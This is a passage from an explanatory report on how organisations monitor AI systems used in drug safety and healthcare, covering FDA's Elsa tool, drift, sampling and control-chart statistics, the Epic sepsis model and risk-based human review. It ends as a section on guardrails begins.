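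The FDA's safeguard is human review, and the agency claims in its announcement that experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and output. The announcement gives no figures for how much they check or how many errors they find. Makary had earlier quoted a reviewer whose work took six minutes instead of two or three days, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify several days' reading in that time. Athni points out that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some, and that such cuts can suddenly reduce the capacity to check.

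FDA officials say AI does not make regulatory decisions today, but they would not rule it out in future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that she does not believe the agency uses Elsa for final decisions. She added that it was unclear who now led and governed the FDA's AI work, since Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had left. In September 2026 the agency appointed Jared Seehafer as its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. By November it had set up two councils to oversee and support its use of AI, which it described as "assistive", according to the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program*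 (2026).

The FDA openly announced many of Elsa's new functions, but the announcements of June 2025 and May 2026 contain no test results for individual tasks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency tested each new use before staff began to rely on it.

### How an average hides drift

The department in the earlier example receives 10,000 reports a month, 2,000 of them serious. Suppose it opens a chat channel for patients. The total stays the same, but 500 reports now come through the chat, 100 of them serious. Patients write in fragments and rarely use medical terms, and the system finds only 60% of their serious reports. It performs as before in the other channels, and its false alarm rate is still 5% in every channel.

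| | Chat channel | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Actually serious | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Serious reports found | 60 | 1,862 | 1,922 |
| Serious reports missed | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 98% | 96.1% |
| Share of reports flagged as serious | 16% | 23.6% | 23.2% |

Overall sensitivity falls from 98% to 96.1%, which a manager could easily take for an ordinary monthly fluctuation. Yet the number of missed serious reports has almost doubled, from 40 to 78, and more than half of them come from a channel that supplies one report in 20. The overall figure is a weighted average:

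*S* = *w* × *S*(new) + (1 − *w*) × *S*(old)

Here *w* is the new channel's share of all serious reports. The fall in the average equals *w* times the gap between the two sensitivities, in this case 5% of 38 percentage points, or 1.9 points. A small new source can therefore perform terribly without much effect on the average, and improvement elsewhere can hide its poor performance completely. If a vendor update enabled the system to find every serious report outside the chat, the overall figure would return to 98% while the system still missed 40 of every 100 serious reports in the chat channel.

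In routine work the department sees only the number of reports and the share that the system flags. That share barely moves overall, from 23.6% to 23.2%. Splitting the same data by source shows that the system flags 16% of chat reports and 23.6% of the rest. This difference does not prove that anything is wrong, because patients may use the chat for milder complaints, but it is a reason to check the chat reports.

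### Noticing a change and dealing with it

The department can recognise a departure from the tested use only if it has written that use down. For the triage system, the context of use might read: "Labels English-language reports on prescription medicines for adults, sent by health professionals. A case handler reads every report labelled non-serious before filing it." An employee can compare the chat channel with this description and see that patients are a new source of reports. A description such as "Supports case processing" would not reveal the change, because it covers almost any use.

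Hospitals need to know how software is used as well as what is installed. British regulations require them to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, with the supplier, brand, version and installation dates. The inventory helps staff trace a changed model, but it would not have shown that people were relying on an adult tool for a child. The Royal College of Radiologists also tells departments to monitor whether all users are using the AI as clinically intended, and recommends surveys or other user feedback, which can reveal problems that a formal audit misses.

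Logs can show some changes in use. For each output, the department can record the source, language and product of the input, the user's role, the task, the model version, and whether the reviewer changed the result. With a language model, it also needs to record the prompts, and someone must sort them by task, since "Is this related?" could be a question about duplicates or about causality. The department can then count outputs and corrections separately for each source and task. A task that is missing from the written context of use deserves attention even if nobody has complained. The department can also set statistical alarms on these counts, but only after someone has split the data by source and task.

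Limits on accepted inputs are more dependable than reminders. The triage system could send every chat report, every report in another language and every report about a child to a person for review. Many case reports omit the patient's age, so the department would have to send those for review too. These limits create work, and if half the reports need human review, someone will be tempted to loosen the rule, which would also change how the system is used.

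A department that wants to go beyond the limits needs change control, the procedure by which it records, assesses, tests and approves a change to a system or its use. In the chat example, the team that wants the channel would notify the person responsible for the triage system before the launch, and together they would ask what could go wrong, such as a serious report missing its deadline. They would then run the system on trial chats without acting on its labels, and have experts label the same chats. The Royal College of Radiologists calls a similar arrangement for scans "shadow mode", because clinicians do not see the AI's results. If the system's sensitivity was 60%, the department would probably keep people reading all chat reports until it had a better system. A new purpose can also change the department's legal duties, so someone should check these before approving the new purpose.

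After the launch, reviewers should sample the chat reports separately. The system now labels 7,678 reports a month as non-serious, of which 420 come from the chat. A random sample of 100 from all of these would contain about five chat reports and, on average, one missed serious report. A sample of 100 chat reports would contain nine or ten missed serious reports. If the department discovers the problem only after several weeks, separating the chat reports also lets it reread 420 reports for each month instead of more than 7,000.

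A change outside the AI system may also require change control. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site that installed a routine software upgrade for its mammography equipment. The AI tool's code had not changed, but the new images differed in contrast and processing, and the tool began to flag nearly half of all studies for recall, three times as many as before. The site recalibrated the tool's threshold for the new images, and the recall rate returned to an acceptable level. Staff noticed this data drift because the false alarms threatened to overwhelm them. If the upgrade had made the tool flag too few women, no extra work would have alerted them. The people who buy equipment, open reporting channels or acquire products therefore need to know whom to tell about such changes.

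Change control works poorly for gradual drift because it depends on requests, and nobody submits one when they start reading each report a little faster. Supervisors have to look for drift by occasionally sitting with reviewers and asking what they still check. Logs can show that a reviewer opened a report for 30 seconds, but not what the reviewer read or what happens to a summary after someone copies it into an email. An assessor may ask for a rough overview before a meeting, and a colleague may later paste it into a document for a regulator.

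The largest gap is the use of tools that the department never approved. If an employee pastes a case report into a public chatbot, perhaps on a personal phone, the approved system's log won't record it. Web traffic records may show some of this use on company computers. A sudden drop in use of the approved tool could mean either that staff have switched to another tool or that they have gone back to doing the work themselves. Punishment alone is likely to make people hide their use of unapproved tools. A manager learns more by asking which jobs the approved tool does badly, because staff have the most reason to use other tools for those jobs.

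## How can a fall in performance be detected?

A department that knows how its staff use an AI system still has to find out whether the system makes more mistakes than it used to. This is difficult in routine work because most reports have no reference label, and having people label every report would remove most of the need for the system.

### Missing, late and wrong labels

The system's sensitivity is

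sensitivity = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

where *TP* (true positives) is the number of serious reports it flags and *FN* (false negatives) is the number it misses. In the earlier example, medical assessors learn *TP* because they read every flagged report anyway, but nobody can fill in *FN* without reading the non-serious pile.

Some labels arrive without anyone requesting them, but late. A hospital may send a follow-up letter six weeks after the first report and mention only then that the patient stayed overnight. If the department compares last month with the same month a year ago, the count of misses will be incomplete for last month and nearly complete for the earlier month, so last month's performance will look better than it was.

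Other fields have the same difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of good reference labels among the main barriers to monitoring.

Labels from people can also be wrong. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe a study in which generative AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and the human abstractor disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. A hospital that blamed every disagreement on the AI would have counted almost twice as many AI errors as there were. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend adjudicating the disagreements, but this misses cases where the human and the AI made the same mistake.

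A second language model can provide labels more cheaply by grading the first one's output. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) recommend this for large volumes of text, preferably with a grader from a different model family and with human experts checking the grader. Most of these researchers work for Google, which develops such models. Using a different model family is sensible because a grader that misreads "kept in overnight" in the same way as the system will approve the system's mistake.

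### Comparing the inputs

Comparing this month's reports with those in the original test needs no labels, so a department can do it cheaply and often. One common measure is the population stability index. The department sorts the reports into groups and compares each group's share now, *a*, with its share in the test, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose patients sent 30% of the reports in the test and health professionals 70%, and patients now send 40%. The population stability index is 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.3) − 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about 0.04. Identical shares would give zero. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so by that standard the mix has barely changed. But with 10,000 reports a month, chance alone would typically move the patients' share by only about half a percentage point, so a significance test would clearly show a change. Neither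 result shows whether the system handles patients' reports any worse.

This method detects data drift but not concept drift, because the index stays at zero when only the correct labels change. The result also depends on how the reports are grouped. A department that groups them only by type of reporter will not notice that doctors have started to paste in text from a new hospital record system. For free text, the department first has to turn each report into numbers, such as word frequencies, and a shift in those numbers is often hard to interpret.

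### Control charts

A control chart plots a figure month by month, with limits that it should rarely cross by chance. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* reports, the usual limits are

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The triage system normally flags 23.6% of 10,000 reports. The standard error is about 0.42 percentage points, so control limits three standard errors from the normal rate are 22.3% and 24.9%. If sensitivity falls from 98% to 90%, the system flags 1,800 serious reports and 400 others, or 22.0% of the total. This is below the lower limit, so it triggers an alarm without the department labelling any reports.

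The share of flagged reports would also fall to 22.0% if the system worked as before but the proportion of serious reports dropped from 20% to about 18.3%. If the proportion of serious reports rose to 21.9% while sensitivity fell to 90%, the two changes would cancel out and the chart would show the usual 23.6%. The formula also assumes that reports arrive independently. A television programme about a medicine can bring in hundreds of similar reports in a week, so real months vary more than the formula predicts. A department would do better to base its limits on the variation in its own past months, but these limits would be wider, making a real fall harder to see.

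The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking the rate of flagged abnormalities and the turnaround time as indirect signs of drift. These indicators are for use between full audits, which compare the AI's output with a reference standard.

### Rereading a random sample

To estimate how many serious reports the system misses, someone has to read some of the reports it labelled non-serious. Suppose an expert reads 200 randomly chosen ones each month, and the department raises an alarm if the expert finds that four or more are serious.

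When the system works normally, 40 of the 7,640 reports in the pile are missed serious ones, so each report in the sample has a probability of *p* = 40/7,640, or 0.52%, of being one. The binomial formula gives the probability of finding exactly *k* of them among *n* reports:

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The probability of no missed reports is 0.99476^200, or 35.0%. The probability of one is 200 × 0.00524 × 0.99476^199, or 36.8%. The probability of two is 19.3%, and of three, 6.7%. These add up to 97.8%, so the chance of four or more, and therefore of a false alarm in any one month, is about 2%.

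If sensitivity falls to 90%, the system misses 200 serious reports a month, the pile grows to 7,800, and *p* rises to 200/7,800, or 2.56%. If the expert recognises only 70% of the missed reports in the sample, the probability that a sampled report is recognised as a miss is 0.7 × 2.56%, or 1.79%.

| Missed reports found in the sample | Sensitivity 98%, perfect reader | Sensitivity 90%, perfect reader | Sensitivity 90%, reader with 70% catch rate |
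|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 7.6% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| 4 or more (alarm) | 2.2% | 75.6% | 48.4% |

The department notices the fall in the first month about 76% of the time if its reader is perfect, and about 48% of the time if the reader catches 70%. In the second case, there is a 27% chance that two months pass without an alarm, and in that time the system misses 400 serious reports.

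If the department knows the reader's catch rate, it can allow for that rate. False alarms are also less frequent with a reader who overlooks 30% of the misses, so the department could sound the alarm when the reader finds three missed reports. The chance of a false alarm would then be about 4% a month, and the chance of noticing the fall in the first month would be about 70%. But a reader's catch rate can decline, for example because the reader has come to trust the system. The reader then finds fewer missed reports, and the system seems to have improved.

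The scheme is also weak against small falls. The drop to 96.1% caused by the chat channel would set off the original alarm in only about 15% of months, even with a perfect reader. A cumulative sum chart handles small, lasting changes better, because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. If *x* is the number of missed reports found this month, the department could calculate

*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(last month) + *x* − 2)

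The expert normally finds about one missed report a month, so *S* keeps returning to zero. Three missed reports a month for four months would never trigger the alarm set at four a month, but they would raise *S* to 4. The department sets the alarm level for *S* according to how many false alarms it can tolerate.

All these figures are valid only if the expert samples reports at random. They don't apply if the expert skips the long reports or takes whichever ones are at the top of the list.

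### Running a system silently

In silent running, which the radiologists call "shadow mode", staff do not see the system's output. People and software judge each case independently, so the system cannot influence the labels that the department scores it against. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend silent running for measuring how well a model works locally and in different groups of patients, and for estimating how many alerts it will produce.

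The method remains useful after launch. When a vendor releases a new version, the department can run it silently beside the current one. Suppose the two versions label 300 of the 10,000 reports differently. An expert can find out which version is right more often by reading only those 300, because both versions gave the same labels to the other 9,700. This won't reveal the errors that the two versions share, so the expert still won't know whether either version is good enough.

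Poursoltan and colleagues point out that running a system silently cannot show whether it improves outcomes once people act on its output, because a silent system has no effect on anyone's work. A department that keeps its old manual process as a comparison also has to pay for both that process and the AI system.

### Reports from users, and "algorithmovigilance"

Staff who work with a system every day notice things that no one thought to measure, but they are more likely to notice some errors than others. An assessor who receives a trivial complaint marked "serious" sees the mistake at once, while a serious report filed as non-serious draws no attention. Rao and colleagues report a warning from experts at NIST's workshops that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or to answer only when they are unhappy. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also consider complaints and serious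 incidents unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI in health.

Drug safety has worked with voluntary, incomplete reports for decades, and in 2021 Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for applying drug safety methods to algorithms in healthcare. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers could all report a suspected harm. A case report would describe what happened to the patient, as it does for a medicine. It would also record the version of the AI system, the hardware, the data preparation steps, other software involved and the events that led up to the error. Automatic logs record only part of this and usually lack the clinical setting.

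An assessor of a suspected drug reaction may ask whether it went away when the patient stopped taking the medicine and came back when the patient took it again. For an AI error, Balendran and colleagues suggest that investigators try to reproduce it, then test the parts of the system separately to find the one responsible. This is easier than with a medicine because rerunning a case through the software harms nobody, but someone must have saved the input and the exact version. Because a language model's answers vary, one failed attempt to reproduce an error proves little.

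They also call for shared terms and definitions, so that two hospitals can recognise that they have reported the same fault, and for a document with each system that lists its known errors by seriousness, frequency and patient group. They have not tried out such a reporting scheme. The comparison with medicines also has limits. A tablet contains the same substance from one year to the next, but last year's reports about an AI system may concern a version that no longer exists. Unlike a patient with a rash, a patient whose case report was wrongly sorted cannot tell that something is wrong.

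Britain already has part of the reporting system needed to detect a fall in performance. The Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects of medicines, also accepts reports about medical devices. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to use the scheme or another incident reporting tool when an AI tool causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not the vendor is involved.

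### Checking only what the system flags

Since medical assessors read the flagged reports anyway, it is tempting to use their decisions to monitor the system. They show its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged reports that really are serious:

PPV = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

Here *FP* (false positives) is the number of false alarms. In the example, the PPV is 1,960/2,360, or 83.1%. If sensitivity falls to 90%, the PPV becomes 1,800/2,200, or 81.8%. The system then misses five times as many serious reports, but the PPV, which is the figure the department watches, falls by little more than one percentage point.

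The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example of a simple and a more thorough audit of an AI tool that looks for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. In the simple version, staff collect all the X-rays that the tool flagged over some period, check each flag against the image and the radiologist's report, and calculate the PPV. They also check whether the emergency doctors had recognised the condition before the radiologist's report arrived. Staff cannot tell from this version how many cases the tool missed.

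In the thorough version, software searches all the radiology reports for mentions of pneumothorax, excluding phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares the results with the tool's findings. An expert radiologist then examines the cases where the report and the tool disagree. This gives the auditors an estimate of sensitivity, but if the original report and the tool both missed a pneumothorax, the case counts as a correct negative and the expert never reviews it.

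The auditors do this first in shadow mode and again once clinicians can see the tool's results. During the shadow phase they also calculate an "enhanced detection rate", which is the share of confirmed cases that the tool found and the radiologist missed. If experts confirm 50 cases and the tool found two that the radiologist missed, the rate is 4%. In live use, the radiologist may have seen the tool's answer before writing the report, so more agreement between the two could mean that the tool has improved or that the radiologist has begun to defer to it.

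The College adds that auditors may not need an expert to settle every case to detect a change over time, as long as they use the same method each time. An imperfect method can still reveal a change if its flaws stay constant. As an illustration, the College suggests a closer review if the rate of disagreement between the tool and people rises from 3% to 8% over two audits in a row. With 100 X-rays in each audit, that rise could easily be chance, but with 1,000 in each it almost certainly would not be. The College leaves sample sizes and thresholds to each hospital, and presents the audit as an example protocol, without results.

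### When a warning prevents the harm

When a system predicts an event that people then try to prevent, successful prevention can make the system's performance appear to fall. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would develop sepsis without early treatment, and misses another ten who will develop it. If nobody acts on the warnings, the model's sensitivity is 30/40, or 75%, and its PPV is 30%. Now suppose doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 15 of the 30 cases. Of the 25 patients who still develop sepsis, the model flagged 15. Its sensitivity appears to have fallen to 60% and its PPV to 15%, although the model has not changed.

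A hospital that mistook this for drift might switch off a useful system or retrain the model on the new records. Retraining would teach the model to rate the kind of patients it used to flag as fairly safe. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that measured performance may change because of the treatment, new working habits, a different mix of patients or real drift, and that monitoring alone often cannot separate these causes.

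The clearest way to separate them is to choose at random which patients' warnings are shown, where that is ethical. Where it is not, a hospital can introduce the system one ward at a time and compare wards with and without it on the same date. It can also compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

This problem mostly does not affect the triage of case reports, because the patient's hospital stay is already over when the report arrives, but it does affect signal detection. If a system flags a link between a tablet and fainting, and doctors then stop prescribing the tablet to frail patients, fewer reports of fainting will come in and the original signal may look exaggerated.

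### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a widely used medical model that did worse than its developer claimed is also about sepsis. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, which means that the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, at the study's alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

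Epic disputed the study, partly over how to determine which patients had sepsis. Epic had used billing codes. One of the researchers conceded that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Later tests mostly supported the critics, although results varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients or stays and found 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for individual results of 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

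The model may have performed poorly in many hospitals from the first day, so this evidence doesn't prove that its performance fell after they installed it. A hospital that never tested the model on its own patients had no baseline for measuring a decline. The case is therefore mainly an argument for local testing before launch.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, while the old version ran silently on the same patients. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. They excluded visits in which patients met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available,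 which removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

The new version is clearly better, but a performance figure depends heavily on how people calculate it. To find 60% of the patients with sepsis, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If researchers count each visit once, between 13% and 26% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis. If they count every score separately and check whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the alerts were right. A department that changes its unit of counting halfway through the year, say from patients to reports, could easily mistake the difference for drift.

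As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### How many organisations monitor their systems?

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of these hospitals monitored it after launch, 82% evaluated its accuracy and 74% checked it for bias. Fewer did these checks for most or all of their models (ASTP, 2025). *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of only 58.1% for monitoring after launch in the same year. The 79% apparently includes hospitals that monitor only some of their models, and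 the 58.1% only those that monitor most or all of them.

Even the lower figure may overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. It comes from a voluntary survey, usually filled in by the chief information officer, in which "monitoring" could mean anything from a regular audit against reference labels to a glance at a dashboard. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals evaluating the accuracy of most or all models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. But over the same period, the share that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%, and those hospitals will find it hard to ask a vendor about a new version.

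A study by Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 2025). The researchers suggest that other hospitals may skip it because of the cost, a lack of technical skill, or a belief that it isn't required.

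These figures cover predictive AI, but by 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). An AI-generated summary of a patient's records is harder to monitor than a sepsis score because there is no single correct summary to compare it with. The surveys also leave out drug companies.

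### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST report describes more broadly why monitoring is difficult. It draws on three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the report team sorted passages from the papers in the same way, which produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these categories to a drug safety department.

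| Category | What people monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Rereading a sample of reports labelled non-serious |
| Operations | Whether the service is reliable | Counting reports stuck in a queue after a server failure |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Recording how often case handlers change a label |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Looking for hidden instructions in submitted documents |
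| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws and rules | Checking that the system keeps the records the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Comparing how soon signals emerge for different groups of patients |

Participants complained that there are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, that it is often unclear what to measure, and that organisations have no plan for when a figure looks wrong. They wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review. Human factors came up more often in their comments than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Information is also scattered, since a developer may not know how customers use its model and customers cannot see inside it. Neither has much incentive to publish failures.

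The report records what experts said, so the number of remarks about a problem does not show how common or harmful it is. It focuses on generative AI, though staff at a hospital with a sepsis model would recognize most of the complaints. Participants repeatedly mentioned cost, including the cost of having people check output, and the shortage of qualified staff. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where the data are easiest to get. In a drug safety department, that would mean charting the share of flagged reports every month, because the software produces the number automatically, and never reading the reports classed as non-serious.

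## How much output should people check?

A department can estimate how many mistakes its AI system makes by rereading a random sample of the output, but this corrects only the mistakes in the sample. To catch more, people have to check more, and in the earlier example, checking all of the non-serious pile takes about 255 hours a month. The department has to decide how much checking each use needs, when it can check less, and which outputs people should read first.

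### The FDA's risk matrix

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives companies a method for judging how closely to examine a model. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists this draft guidance as still awaiting finalisation. A company first states the question the model helps to answer and the context of use. It then separately rates model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong answer would be. Model risk rises with either rating.

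The FDA illustrates this with two invented examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in the earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after dosing. The company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the choice. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly, so the model risk is high. In the second, a model checks the fill level of an injectable medicine using images of every vial. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the risk medium.

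A company can't use such a rating to justify removing the checks that produced it. If the vial manufacturer took "medium" as a reason to stop measuring samples, the model would become the only evidence and the risk would be high. A department that wants to check less therefore has to rate the arrangement it plans to adopt. It also has to consider what reviewers do in practice, because if a case handler approves every label unread, the system has as much influence as it would with no reviewer.

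The FDA wants oversight and performance standards to match the risk, but it gives no formula for turning a risk rating into a number of checks. CIOMS describes a questionnaire that Canada's government uses to score automated decision systems. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. The results place each system in one of four impact levels. Scores make systems easier to compare, but someone still has to decide how many case reports to reread.

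The same system may also need more checking for some reports than for others. CIOMS lists new substances, clinical trial cases and medicines used in a public health emergency as high-risk contexts. According to the FDA, companies generally keep their procedures for monitoring drugs after approval on file for inspectors instead of submitting them. A company may therefore start using a system before any outsider has looked at the system's rating.

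### Starting high and stepping down

CIOMS suggests that people check a large share of the output at launch. If performance holds, they can gradually check less often, check fewer outputs, or check each one less thoroughly. The organisation should decide beforehand which figures would justify a reduction or its reversal. If performance slips, people may review all the output until it is acceptable again. The organisation can also retrain the model, or withdraw it if repairs don't work or cost too much.

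CIOMS sets no numbers for any of this. In *Why AI Is Changing What Good Validation Looks Like*, Bryant suggests that after twelve consecutive months of dependable results, people might check only the extracted fields in which the system has low confidence. A single report can have 200 or 300 fields, and he writes that most organisations still check every one. Bryant manages AI products at ArisGlobal, which sells drug safety software. He acknowledges that regulators have not confirmed they would accept this approach.

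Twelve months is a weak criterion by itself. At a company that receives 50 reports a month, twelve months covers 600 reports, while in the earlier example it covers more than 90,000 non-serious labels. The results also depend on the reviewer. At full review, a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% corrects 28 of the 40 missed serious reports. If the department assumes there were no other misses, it calculates the system's sensitivity as 1,960/1,988, or 98.6%. A reviewer who catches only 20% corrects eight, which raises the apparent sensitivity to 99.6% and makes it look as if the department needs less checking.

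Bryant argues that review counts as evidence only if the organisation also tracks the reviewer's performance. A department could do this by mixing reports whose correct labels it already knows into the reviewer's work. CIOMS similarly suggests that staff practise on simulated wrong outputs during training.

The department should know the system's sensitivity, adjusted for misses that reviewers overlook, before it switches from reading every non-serious report to reading a sample. It needs this figure for the model version now in use and for each source of reports, since a good average can hide poor performance on one source. It also needs to estimate how many more mistakes will get through, and someone responsible for patient safety should accept that number. Moving from full review to a 10% sample would leave about 25 more serious reports misfiled each month. A good record gives some assurance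 that the number won't be much higher, but it doesn't prevent those 25 errors.

Staff should need much less evidence to increase checking than to reduce it. An alarm from the random sample should be enough to restore full review while they investigate, because a false alarm takes up some working time, while a delay could leave hundreds of serious reports misclassified. A new model version, a rewritten prompt or a new source of reports should also lead to more checking, even if the monitoring figures haven't changed, because the earlier results were for a different system or use.

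CIOMS recommends that reviewers concentrate on the outputs affected by a change. For example, if a vendor alters how the system reads scanned letters, reviewers should start with scanned letters. The department can also keep a set of inputs with known correct outputs and run them again after every change. This quickly shows whether the new version has lost an ability the old one had, but it tests only for problems that someone has already thought of.

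### Three ways to check the same pile

Suppose the department compares three schemes for finding the 40 serious reports in the non-serious pile. Reviewers take two minutes per report and have a catch rate of 70%. The number of missed reports that remain is

remaining = *M* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

where *M* is the number of missed reports, *s* is the share of them that reviewers get to read, and *c* is the catch rate. For the third scheme, the system gives each label a confidence score, and people read the fifth of the pile with the lowest scores. Suppose this fifth contains 75% of the misses.

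| Scheme | Reports read | Hours a month | Misses among them | Misses corrected | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 7,640 | 255 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Random 10% | 764 | 25 | 4 | about 3 | about 37 |
| Least confident fifth | 1,528 | 51 | 30 | 21 | 19 |

When people review only the fifth of outputs with the lowest confidence, they correct three-quarters as many mistakes as they would by reviewing everything, and they do it in a fifth of the time. They correct hardly any mistakes by reviewing a random sample.

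The third scheme's advantage depends entirely on the 75% figure. If the least confident fifth contained only 20% of the misses, reviewers would correct about six and leave 34, and an hour of their work would correct no more misses than an hour spent on randomly chosen reports. The department can measure this share during the full review at launch by recording the confidence score of every label that reviewers correct. But the share can change later, and reviewers who read only the uncertain reports will not see the change.

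### Confident mistakes

A classifier's confidence score measures how strongly the features it has learned point to one label. A simple triage classifier adds these up into a number *z* and converts it into a probability:

P(serious) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

In such a system, words like "admitted" raise *z* and words like "mild" lower it. If *z* is zero, the probability that the report is serious is 50%, and the report goes to a person. Suppose a patient writes that she blacked out, had a mild headache and "ended up on the ward till Tuesday". If the system was trained on doctors' letters, "blacked out" and "ward" may add nothing to *z*, while "mild" lowers it to −4. The formula does not account for most of the sentence being unfamiliar, so the system puts the probability that the report is serious at less than 2%, which makes this one of its most confident non-serious labels.

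Suppose the system begins to misjudge 100 more serious reports a month in this way. Reviewers still read the least confident fifth and still correct 21 labels, so their work looks normal, but the number of misfiled serious reports rises from 19 to 119. To notice this, the department has to check a random sample of the reports that nobody would otherwise read. Checking 200 takes under seven hours. With an alarm set at two missed reports, the department would detect the problem in the first month about 71% of the time and would get a false alarm in about 2% of normal months.

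A vendor's test data suggest that people who check only low-confidence outputs could miss errors. IQVIA, which sells drug safety software, tested its AI assistant on 2,753 records between April and August 2025 and reported 97% accuracy across more than 500,000 data points. Flanagan (2025), who leads IQVIA's work on AI governance, writes in *Building Trust through Governance* that the assistant's confidence scores were unreliable about 3% of the time, and that in these cases it was very confident in its wrong predictions. She concludes that companies need several layers of checks, but she does not define "unreliable" or say how many of the assistant's errors came with high confidence. If nearly all of them did, checking only low-confidence outputs would have caught almost none.

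Language models add another difficulty because they can state a weak conclusion confidently. *Confident but unsupported* (2026), an audit of language models on liver injury caused by medicines, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate what they show. A model that works without documents can also treat a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. That would be especially misleading for a new medicine, since too few patients may have taken it for a side effect to appear in published research.

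### Guardrails

A department can also use fixed rules that do not depend on the system's confidence to decide which outputs to send to people. Developers call such rules guardrails. *Safeguarding large language models* describes them as programmable, rule-based measures that sit between users and the model.

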